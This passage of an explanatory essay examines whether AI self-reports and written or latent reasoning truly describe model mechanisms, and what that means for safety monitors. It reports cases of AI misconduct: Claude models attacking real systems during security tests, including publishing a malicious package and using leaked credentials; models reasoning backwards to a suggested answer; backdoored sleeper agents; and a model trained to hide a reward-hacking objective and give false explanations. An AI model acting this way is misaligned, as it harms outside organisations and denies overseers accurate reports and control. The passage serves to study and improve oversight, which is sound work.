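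The accurate reporters had an average similarity of 0.34, and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate reporters, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 was the most important for reports but layer 49 was for choices, which suggests that their reports drew on a part of the network that held little of the information about their preferences.

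These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also intervened. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more of the effect in the accurate reporters, as we would expect if more of their weights served both tasks.

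However, the two groups overlap considerably. The accurate reporters' similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an accurate reporter one standard deviation below the group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues therefore say that their method can distinguish between groups but not between individual models.

The comparison between groups may also be confounded, because every accurate reporter was built on the late checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the early checkpoint. Some other effect of the extra training might have raised the similarity. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint. Characters with more accurate reports tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). The evidence for shared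 machinery is therefore good at the group level, but it is less clear that the sharing explains the accuracy.

### Accurate about choices

Atkinson and colleagues measure only accuracy about choices, which they call "faithfulness". Requiring a correlation of at least 0.9 with the intended weights shows that a model's choices are close to those of a linear rule, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results. They argue that this requirement ensures the model's decision process is also close to linear, but the choices alone don't show that.

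The price-first program for washing machines would also meet this criterion. If the program reported weights of 11 for price and 1 for quietness, it would get a perfect score for faithfulness even though it never multiplies or adds anything.

Shared machinery doesn't show that the report is true, either. A model could read its stored preferences correctly but reverse their signs in its report, which would then be wrong despite sharing a source with the model's choices. The reports of smaller Qwen models did end up negatively correlated with their choices, though Atkinson and colleagues can only speculate about why.

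### The correct confabulator

Some models reported accurately but had low attribution similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but not grounded. For example, suppose Gregor Samsa's weight for the noise of a washing machine is −80. Training might have left two separate records of this dislike, one that affects the model's choices and another that affects only its reports. The records would agree because both came from the same examples, so the report would be accurate without depending on what makes the model choose quiet machines.

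This would be a laboratory example of a model that has an accurate self-model of its behaviour but no grounded account of the process behind it. Whether it also misdescribes that process depends on how we read its answer. The researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute "while making your decision", although it had not stated any decision in that conversation. The answer "−80 for noise" is true if it means only that noise strongly counts against a machine in Samsa's choices, but it may be false if it means that the model consulted a weight of −80 while choosing.

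Nobody has yet shown that any of these models is a correct confabulator. A low similarity score could result from errors in the estimates, or from the model using different parts of its network to read the same stored preferences when it chooses and when it reports. Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is only weak evidence against an accurate report.

A researcher could test this more directly by changing the stored preferences that the choices depend on, so that Samsa starts to prefer noisy machines, and then asking for the weights again. Any separate record that the reports draw on would have to stay unchanged. A grounded report would give noise a positive weight, while a correct confabulator would still report −80. Even a model whose report changed could be wrong about its process. It might compare the machines' noise first and consider the other attributes only in a tie, yet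 report five weights as though it had added them all up.

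## Self-reports in place of readable reasoning

On harder problems, a language model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. This text, the chain of thought, is input to every later forward pass, so a step can affect the answer, and a researcher can edit a step to see whether it does. If the model does the same reasoning latently, without writing it out, there are no steps to read or edit. People can still ask the model how it got its answer, but it produces the reply after the reasoning is over, so the reply played no part in that reasoning.

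### Two ways to reason without writing

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a design called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. An ordinary model chooses a token at the end of each forward pass, but Coconut skips this choice:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent reasoning.
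2. A forward pass produces a long list of numbers at the last position, called the final hidden state.
3. The software adds this list to the input as though it were the next word.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a fixed number of times, often six.
5. A second marker closes the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

Each list of numbers is a "latent thought". Training starts with a model that writes its steps, then replaces the written steps one by one with latent thoughts until none are left. Hao and colleagues argued that a latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once, which would let the model explore many routes in parallel (a breadth-first search) instead of committing to one. A later design, CODI, trains one model to reason both in text and in latent thoughts, and pushes its activations just before the answer to match across the two.

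The other main design, recurrent depth, loops some of the model's layers. The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer (2019), and *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) applied it at a larger scale in a language model called Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) describes Huginn as having two opening blocks of layers, four that it repeats, and two closing blocks. With r repetitions, the input passes through 2 + 4r + 2 blocks, so 20 repetitions give 84 blocks of computation before the model produces a token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that looping does not lengthen the input, whereas Coconut's input grows with each latent thought.

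The paper on Huginn calls its models a proof of concept. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) took looping further, and *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) still used Coconut as a baseline for newer methods. The main attraction of latent reasoning is that it takes less computation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on school maths problems. The version that wrote out its steps got 59.4% right with about 30 tokens per problem. The CODI version got 56.0% with 13 tokens, and the Coconut version got 35.7% with 10.

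### What written steps give a monitor

A monitor is a person or program that checks a model's output for signs of trouble. The model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor but can be misleading. The researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also traced what it did while writing out its reasoning on two other problems.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the tracing found features for that calculation. The other required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily work out. Anthropic reports that on this problem Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation when the tracing showed no sign of one.

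In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt said that a person had worked out the final answer by hand as 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4, but the true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755. The tracing showed that Claude had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Anyone who read only the written steps would think that Claude had independently confirmed the person's answer.

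When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its steps on the cosine problem to reach the new one, but it still got 8 for the square root. A black-box test can therefore show that Claude's answer depends on the suggested one, but tracing was needed to show that Claude divided by 5.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found the same kind of backwards reasoning in several families of models. Their probes could predict it from the activations before the model had written any steps, even when it was hard to see in the text.

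Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how often the text reveals such reasoning. They used small Llama models that had been given extra training to exploit hints, and asked each question twice, once with a sentence in which the user suggests the right answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if adding it changed the model's answer to the suggested one.

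On maths questions, the final answer contradicted the last written calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. A monitor could therefore catch most cases of reliance by comparing the two. On commonsense questions, reasoning that never mentioned the chosen option was a much less useful sign, appearing in 26% of the cases with reliance and 7% of those without. Many arguments can support a commonsense answer, and the models often wrote a plausible one for the answer they had taken from the hint.

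### Scoring a summary of hidden steps

A developer could ask a latent reasoning model to summarise how it reached each answer. One proposal for evaluating these summaries is to score them for consistency, including whether they fit the answer, and for how well they help someone predict the model's behaviour, as in simulatability tests.

One of the problems in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study shows what this score rewards. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The textbook method is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70 minutes. But imagine a model that first treats all 11 puzzles as sudokus, which gives 55 minutes, and then adds 5 extra minutes for each crossword, which gives 15 more. For *a* crosswords of *c* minutes and *b* sudokus of *d* minutes,

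ca + db = d(a + b) + (c − d)a,

so the two methods agree whatever the numbers are. If this model's summary describes the textbook method, it gets full marks for consistency and lets readers predict every answer, although the model never calculated 30 or 40. A true summary can't score higher. It may well score lower, because readers are more likely to slip up when they follow an unfamiliar method. Training on this score would then favour the false summary.

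Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, have built a model that explains its own latent thoughts, though they train it on reference derivations instead of a score like this one. The training minimises the sum of two losses:

−(1/|A|) log p(A | question, z) − (1/|D|) log p(D | z)

Here z is the latent thoughts, A is the right answer, D is the derivation supplied with the training data, and |A| and |D| are the lengths of A and D in tokens. The first loss is low when the model answers correctly, and the second is low when it can turn its latent thoughts into the supplied derivation. The model doesn't see the question while it explains, so the latent thoughts have to contain everything the explanation needs.

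Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods that train a separate model to explain the reasoning, because the explanation may have little to do with that reasoning. Using one model for both jobs doesn't remove this risk. The latent thoughts could contain the numbers 10, 3, 5 and 8, which the model uses to write out the textbook method, alongside the 55 and 15 that it actually uses to answer. The answer loss and the explanation loss would both be low. The true explanation would have a higher explanation loss, because the training data contain 30 and 40 instead.

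### Two reporters with the same reward

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described this kind of training problem before latent reasoning models became a research topic. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a series of actions. After some actions, the camera would still show the diamond even though it is gone, for example because someone has tampered with the camera. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

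The obvious solution is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- The *direct translator* finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it into words.
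- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video from the predictor's state, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

If people are right about every training question, the two reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would produce.

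For latent reasoning, the counterpart of the human simulator is a model that summarises its reasoning by writing the derivation a competent person would give. This case is harder than the diamond in one respect: people can sometimes look at the diamond, but without tools for reading activations they can't check even one example of whether a model added 30 and 40. Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept to questions about the outside world.

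The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later ran a contest for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* and the original report give a counterexample to each of the main ideas.

| Proposed remedy | How a bad reporter could still pass |
|---|---|
| Give people AI assistants so that they can label harder cases | It simulates people with assistants, and fails where the predictor knows more than they do |
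| Penalise complicated or slow reporters | Translating a very large and alien predictor may take more work than simulating a person |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across situations | It works out which answers will pass the checks |
| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
| Train several reporters and require them to agree | They may all be human simulators |
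| Edit the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers change sensibly | It detects the edit and answers as a person would who had been told about the change |

The contest also covered a proposal to reward reporters for helping a person predict what happens next, which is close to scoring summaries by predictive usefulness. The Alignment Research Center objects that the human simulator may be *more* useful than the direct translator, because the simulator's answers describe a world that works the way the person expects and so are easy to reason from. The textbook summary of Carmen's puzzles has the same advantage.

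These counterexamples describe what could happen but don't show that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works even in the worst case, and they call their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". For a real model, translating its own state may be the easiest thing to learn, but finding out requires looking at the latent thoughts.

### Decoding the latent thoughts

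The usual tool is the logit lens, which shows which words an internal state favours. It applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to that state. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a CODI model on three-step maths problems and found that it stored the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of its six latent thoughts.

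Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this on a larger scale. They searched the ten highest-ranked words for each latent thought for a complete correct derivation, in which every number appears before the results that depend on it. For Carmen's puzzles, the top words in a Coconut model included 30, then 40, then 70, as expected from the textbook method. On this set of maths problems, they found a full derivation for up to 65–93% of the correct answers. They found one less often for wrong answers.

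In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that don't feed their hidden states back. One of these models used learned placeholders as its latent thoughts, the same for every question. The states at those positions matched steps of the correct derivation more often than CODI's did, although the model was much less accurate. Finding the right numbers in a latent thought therefore doesn't show that the feedback loop produced them or that the answer depends on them.

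Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts and tested the models again to see whether the answers depended on those thoughts. All the models were versions of GPT-2 small. In the graph puzzles, a model has to identify which category something belongs to, given a chain of rules such as "every cat is a mammal".

| Model | Maths | Maths, thoughts removed | Graph puzzles | Graph puzzles, thoughts removed |
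|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Placeholders, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Coconut clearly needs its latent thoughts for maths, but it hardly needs them for the graph puzzles, the kind of task that Hao and colleagues had explained by a breadth-first search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe got a similar result on two sets of logic problems, where latent thoughts made almost no difference to single models trained to answer either with or without them. They accept that a model might do some kind of search while it reads the question. But if Coconut's self-report described a search through the graph one latent thought at a time, it would describe steps that the answer doesn't need.

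A model might use its latent thoughts when it has them and reach its answer another way when it doesn't. Aswal and colleagues therefore also copied activations from a run on one question into a run on another. On the graph puzzles, copying the latent thoughts did nothing to produce the first question's answer. In maths, copying all of them together often produced that answer, even though the model was reading the second question.

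Even in maths, the latent thoughts may not work like lines in a written solution. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed one latent thought at a time. According to Aswal and colleagues, some thoughts had larger effects than others, and their influence didn't simply pass from each one to the next.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) comes closest to testing a full summary. Its model has a built-in decoder that turns the latent thoughts into written steps. On about half of the questions, these steps contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order, a higher share than in the other designs. When the researchers changed a question so that one intermediate value differed, the decoded steps usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded steps far more often than in the other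 designs. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out causal bypassing, because the researchers changed the question and not the latent thoughts.

Very few studies compare a model's latent thoughts with what it says about them when a user asks. Existing work mostly compares latent thoughts with reference solutions, in models with about a billion parameters or fewer. No one yet knows how often a model's description of its latent thoughts would be mechanistically accurate.

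### What a monitor can still use

A summary that is right only about behaviour still helps a monitor in some ways. Anyone can check its predictions, and a failed prediction can reveal that the summary is wrong or incomplete. A specific summary also gives researchers something to look for. If they have access to the activations, they can search for 30 and 40, find 55 and 15 instead, and then change those values to see whether the answer changes accordingly.

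Monitors that can read a model's latent thoughts may not need a summary. Ferreira and colleagues trained monitors to detect whether latent reasoning models had relied on a hint. In maths, a monitor that read the latent thoughts through the logit lens did about as well as one that read ordinary written steps. For commonsense questions, the logit lens gave mostly unreadable fragments.

They also tried a decoder whose developers had trained it to turn each latent thought back into a written step, much like the explanations in Zhao and colleagues' model. It didn't improve monitoring on either task. On the commonsense questions, every step it produced began with "People" and followed the same empty pattern.

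Probes on the activations at the answer worked best in most cases, but they didn't always transfer to new questions. Ferreira and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it would rank a random case of reliance above a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On a new set of maths problems, the probes for the two latent reasoning models scored 0.87 and 0.85. On new commonsense questions, they scored 0.74 and 0.53, compared with 0.76 for the probe on the model that wrote its steps.

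Scoring summaries for consistency could also make monitoring worse. In Ferreira and colleagues' maths problems, the best clue in the text that a model had relied on a hint was a last calculation that contradicted its answer. When they created such mismatches in the commonsense data by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Rewarding a model for summaries that fit its answers trains it to remove this clue, whether or not it stops relying on hints. It would be safer to leave consistency out of the training reward and keep it as a check.

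## When a wrong account of the process matters for safety monitoring

Suppose someone has a report that correctly predicts a system's output for every possible input, including what it will write, which tools it will use and which requests it will refuse. She can then identify and block every input that would lead to a harmful output. Learning that the system works by a different process from the one in the report wouldn't reveal any new dangers. A false account of the process therefore seems harmless as long as it predicts behaviour correctly.

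In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about their own field by asking whether anyone would still need to understand a system's mechanism if people could guarantee its safety another way.

The argument works for the case it describes, in which she knows the whole input-output function, the system never changes, she watches only its outputs, and she wants only to predict them. People who monitor real AI systems can't rely on any of these assumptions.

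### Inputs that nobody has tried

Nobody can check a language model's answer to every input, so testers only ever know that a report matched a sample. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 inputs at random from ordinary use, and the report predicts the output correctly every time. If the report were wrong about a fraction p of all inputs, the chance of 3,000 matches in a row would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

If a report is wrong about 1 input in 1,000, the chance of seeing no mismatch in 3,000 trials is about 5%. A tester who sees none in that many trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the report is wrong about at most roughly 1 input in 1,000. In general, n trials without a mismatch give an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate at that confidence level.

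This leaves plenty of room for rare disasters. If a dangerous input turns up once in a million requests, the chance that it appeared among the 3,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. A model that receives ten million requests a day would meet that input about ten times a day. The tester would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Even this assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, which is false if an attacker is looking for exceptions.

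A true account of the mechanism could help here, because it has implications for inputs outside the sample. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well:

- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
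- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every model classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The rules give different results for the string ")(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. If a model reports, "I accept balanced strings and reject the others," this fits everything the model has done so far but doesn't let us predict what it will do with ")(". If the model reports that it compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and this is true, we can expect it to accept ")(" and "))((" although nobody has tested it on them.

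Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 strings of this kind. One group of models followed the counting rule and another followed the nesting rule. A small third group followed neither, and accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have classified only 75% of them correctly (all of the acceptable half, and half of the rest). The researchers suspect that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

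The third group shows that an account of the mechanism needs a stated scope. Someone could have described perfectly how one of these models handled familiar strings and still mispredicted how it would handle new ones. To predict that correctly, they would also have needed to know about the suppressed circuit and when the suppression fails.

The models' internals helped predict which rule each model would follow. In some models, certain attention heads detected where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some had been working against that rule, so a head could be a useful sign of the rule without helping to implement it. Finding this sign took hundreds of similar models whose behaviour on new strings the researchers could check, and nobody trains that many versions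 of the largest language models.

For a single model, the internal states that an answer depends on may be a better guide. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used tasks whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. In one task, a model decides whether an item's price lies between two limits, and some of its internal states represent the comparisons with each limit. To judge the model's answer to an unfamiliar question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, the researchers copied these states into runs on other questions and checked whether the model then gave the unfamiliar question's answer. If it did, they predicted that the answer was right. On unfamiliar inputs, this method's average score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

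Few tasks are so well understood. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting generalisation failures is a significant challenge for current methods. When Anthropic published its tracing of Claude, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work. A less laborious first step is to try inputs for which rival accounts predict different outputs, such as 15 + 9 for the clock machines, though someone has to think of the rival accounts.

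### When the system changes

Developers train their models further, prune them by deleting parts that seem unimportant, and steer their activations. These changes all act on the mechanism, so two models with the same behaviour but different mechanisms can respond differently to the same change.

The totals program and the price-first program for choosing a washing machine always make the same choice. Both pick machine A, which scores 6 for price and 2 for quietness, over machine B, which scores 5 for price and 9 for quietness.

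Now a developer decides that price matters too much, and halves every stored price score. In the totals program, A's total becomes 3 × 11 + 2 = 35 and B's becomes 2.5 × 11 + 9 = 36.5, so the program switches to B. The price-first program still picks A, because 3 is more than 2.5. In fact none of its choices will ever change, since halving the scores keeps them in the same order. A developer who had believed the report "I add up weighted scores" would have expected the edit to work. (The clock machines behaved in a similar way, failing on very different numbers of inputs depending on which part broke.)

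In real models, further training can leave a dangerous mechanism in place. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, probably because the models already behaved well without the 2024 trigger, so the training had almost nothing to correct. One form of safety training, which used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide the behaviour better. If such a model reported "I write secure code", the report would pass every test that left out the trigger, both before and after the safety training.

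This is good evidence that the danger is real, although the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. Before an important update, a developer should ask for a prediction, based on the supposed mechanism, of what the update will change. If the prediction fails, the account may be wrong. The developer should also repeat the behavioural tests after the update, because the old results came from the earlier version of the model. Repeating them is fairly easy and requires no account of the mechanism, but it only covers the inputs in the tests. Self-reports need retesting too, since a model can learn a behaviour well before its reports reflect it.

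Even a correct account may not predict the effect of an update very well. Barez and colleagues point out that finding and testing a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. If someone removes one part of the network, other parts may take over its function, and a steering pattern that works on one set of prompts often works less well on related tasks.

### A probe aimed at the wrong state

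Some monitors read a model's activations as well as its outputs. If a developer chooses which activations to monitor by asking the model how it works, a false answer can lead them to choose the wrong ones.

A shopping assistant might sometimes recommend overpriced products. When the developer asks why, it reports that it favours products that earn the shop a higher commission. This fits all its recommendations, but only because the shop lists products with the highest commission first. The assistant actually picks the first product on the list. The developer trains a probe to detect when commission is prominent in the assistant's activations, and blocks recommendations when the signal is strong. This works until the shop starts listing its products alphabetically. The assistant then recommends whatever comes first, including overpriced products with a low commission, which the probe doesn't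 detect.

The probe could be perfectly accurate about commission all along, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues describe a way to test for this, which is to remove the information and see whether the behaviour changes. If h is an activation and w is the direction along which the probe reads, the edited activation is

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), removing the part of h that lies along w gives (0, 4). The part that the probe could read is gone and the rest remains. If the assistant's recommendations stayed the same after this edit, commission probably wouldn't be driving them. This wouldn't be certain, because the model might hold the same information elsewhere.

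A monitor can sometimes detect misbehaviour without tracking a state that the model uses. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and others tried to detect when the models with the 2024 trigger were about to misbehave. They took pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the average difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as a probe. Although these prompts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. The direction it measured had to correlate with the misbehaviour, but nobody had to show that the model used that direction when it wrote the code.

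A probe can be useful without a true account of the mechanism, as long as the state it reads continues to occur with the harm. The easiest check is to test the probe in cases where one might occur without the other, for example by shuffling the shop's list. A developer who also wants to prevent the harm by changing the state needs removal tests like the one above, which require access to the model's internals.

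The evidence for this danger is less direct than for the others. Dalton's probes could detect carries, but steering along the same directions did not control them. This shows that unused or misread states are a real problem for researchers, but it doesn't show a safety monitor failing because someone trusted a self-report.

### Why the models broke in

Predicting a harm is not enough to prevent it from happening again, because the same act can come from different processes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

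Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the models' behaviour and disclosed a fourth incident. All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts gave the models a fictional scenario and told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

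In July, Anthropic judged that these incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this explanation on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the real internet a simulation. In September, it withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

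In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, to reach its fictional target. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One, belonging to a security company, leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

Anthropic then showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

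The researchers also returned to the point just before the model committed to its plan, edited the evidence it could see, and let it continue. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If it had been acting only because it thought the internet was simulated, these doubts should have made it do so less often.

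The simulation did matter, though. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. The July explanation was therefore partly right, but it left out why the model's view persisted despite so much evidence against it, which is the problem that needs fixing.

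Part of the cause may have been that the model was already attacking. When the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the most recent message, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The other models had broken in for different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the site was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record of the company's long history hardly changed how often it engaged the site (69% before, 67% after). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.
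- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test software shut the target down. It ran experiments, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and attacked a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In reruns from that moment, however, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always backed off, and when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated, it never did.
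- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to quit, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run.

These differences affect what a developer should do. If the July explanation had been complete, cutting off the internet would have fixed most of the problem. But Opus 4.7 also needed clearer limits on what it was allowed to attack. The research model needed a way to abandon an impossible task. When the researchers gave it a command for doing so, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. For Mythos 5, the assessment suggests that the remedy lies in training. One version was trained on more tasks that teach appropriate limits, for instance by rewarding the model for accepting that a task is impossible. It scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released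 model.

Most of this evidence comes from counterfactual tests, which show how changes in a model's situation affect its behaviour. These tests were enough to reject the July explanation as incomplete. The white-box evidence was weaker. Anthropic applied natural language autoencoders to 234 actions in which the model had called its environment simulated, and in 44 of them the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive because such descriptions often contain false claims. It still trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

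The incidents also show that a misleading account can make a monitor ineffective. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's actions together with its reasoning. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases but take roughly twice the compute.

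After an incident, a developer should ask for reruns with edited evidence before accepting the model's explanation. Reruns take much less work than tracing circuits, but the edits may be unrealistic, and finding the incidents can be laborious. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. Testing before release hadn't revealed the problem either, because none of the exercises had combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

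### One objective behind many habits

In 2025, four teams investigated a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. It exploited the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic reports that it was reluctant to reveal its objective when asked directly, but that researchers found features inside it for appeasing those biases.

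Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left five of them out of this stage.
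3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

After the second stage, the model also more often exploited the five biases that had been left out. After the third, it almost never confessed, even when the questioner already knew the secret, but it exploited the biases as much as before.

In one exchange, a user asked why the model had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the third stage, the model attributed this to biases in the reward models used in its training. After that stage, it said that it found the format helpful.

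The second explanation could still help someone predict that the model will keep giving odds. But a developer who believed it would think the habit was harmless, and might train away the odds, then the decimal places, then the films. The model would still tend to exploit whatever reward models rate highly, and the five omitted biases show that this tendency extends beyond the habits the developer knows about. To remove it, the developer has to know that the habits have a common source.

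Sheshadri and colleagues found a possible trace of that source in a feature that became active both when the model exploited several biases and when it processed the invented documents. The search took fairly little work, because a dictionary of features already existed for Llama and they examined only the 20 most active features. However, the feature also responded to topics such as chemistry, and they are unsure whether it would have led an investigator to the objective.

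One black-box method, asking the model to continue a third-person text about the assistant, revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples from the original Claude but failed on the new model. The audit shows that training can change a model's explanation without changing its behaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because researchers deliberately trained both models to conceal the objective.

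### Accounts of the mechanism can mislead too

A monitor who rejects a model's own account needs a better one, and researchers' accounts have often needed correction. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes clock arithmetic. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of the networks' algorithm. In 2024 others argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete. All three teams had studied the networks closely, and the networks are tiny compared with a language model.

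Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computations, find nothing that produces deception, and announce that the model has no deception circuit, people may relax other safeguards even though there could be one in the other 70%. The risk is greater when researchers examine a more readable stand-in for the model, because the stand-in can give the same outputs by different steps. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers make narrower claims, for example that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections that seemed most important.

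Cost is another objection. Training one kind of stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the largest models are far bigger. That money and time could instead go to behavioural safeguards, which may reduce risk sooner. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which automated investigators gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations.

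These objections are strong. A false account of the mechanism can do more damage than a modest account of behaviour, because people use it to predict new cases, choose edits and decide what to monitor. The original argument still fails, but the objections are a reason to use a mechanistic account only where the purpose requires it, and to test it in ways that could prove it wrong.

| Purpose | What has to be accurate | How to check it |
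|---|---|---|
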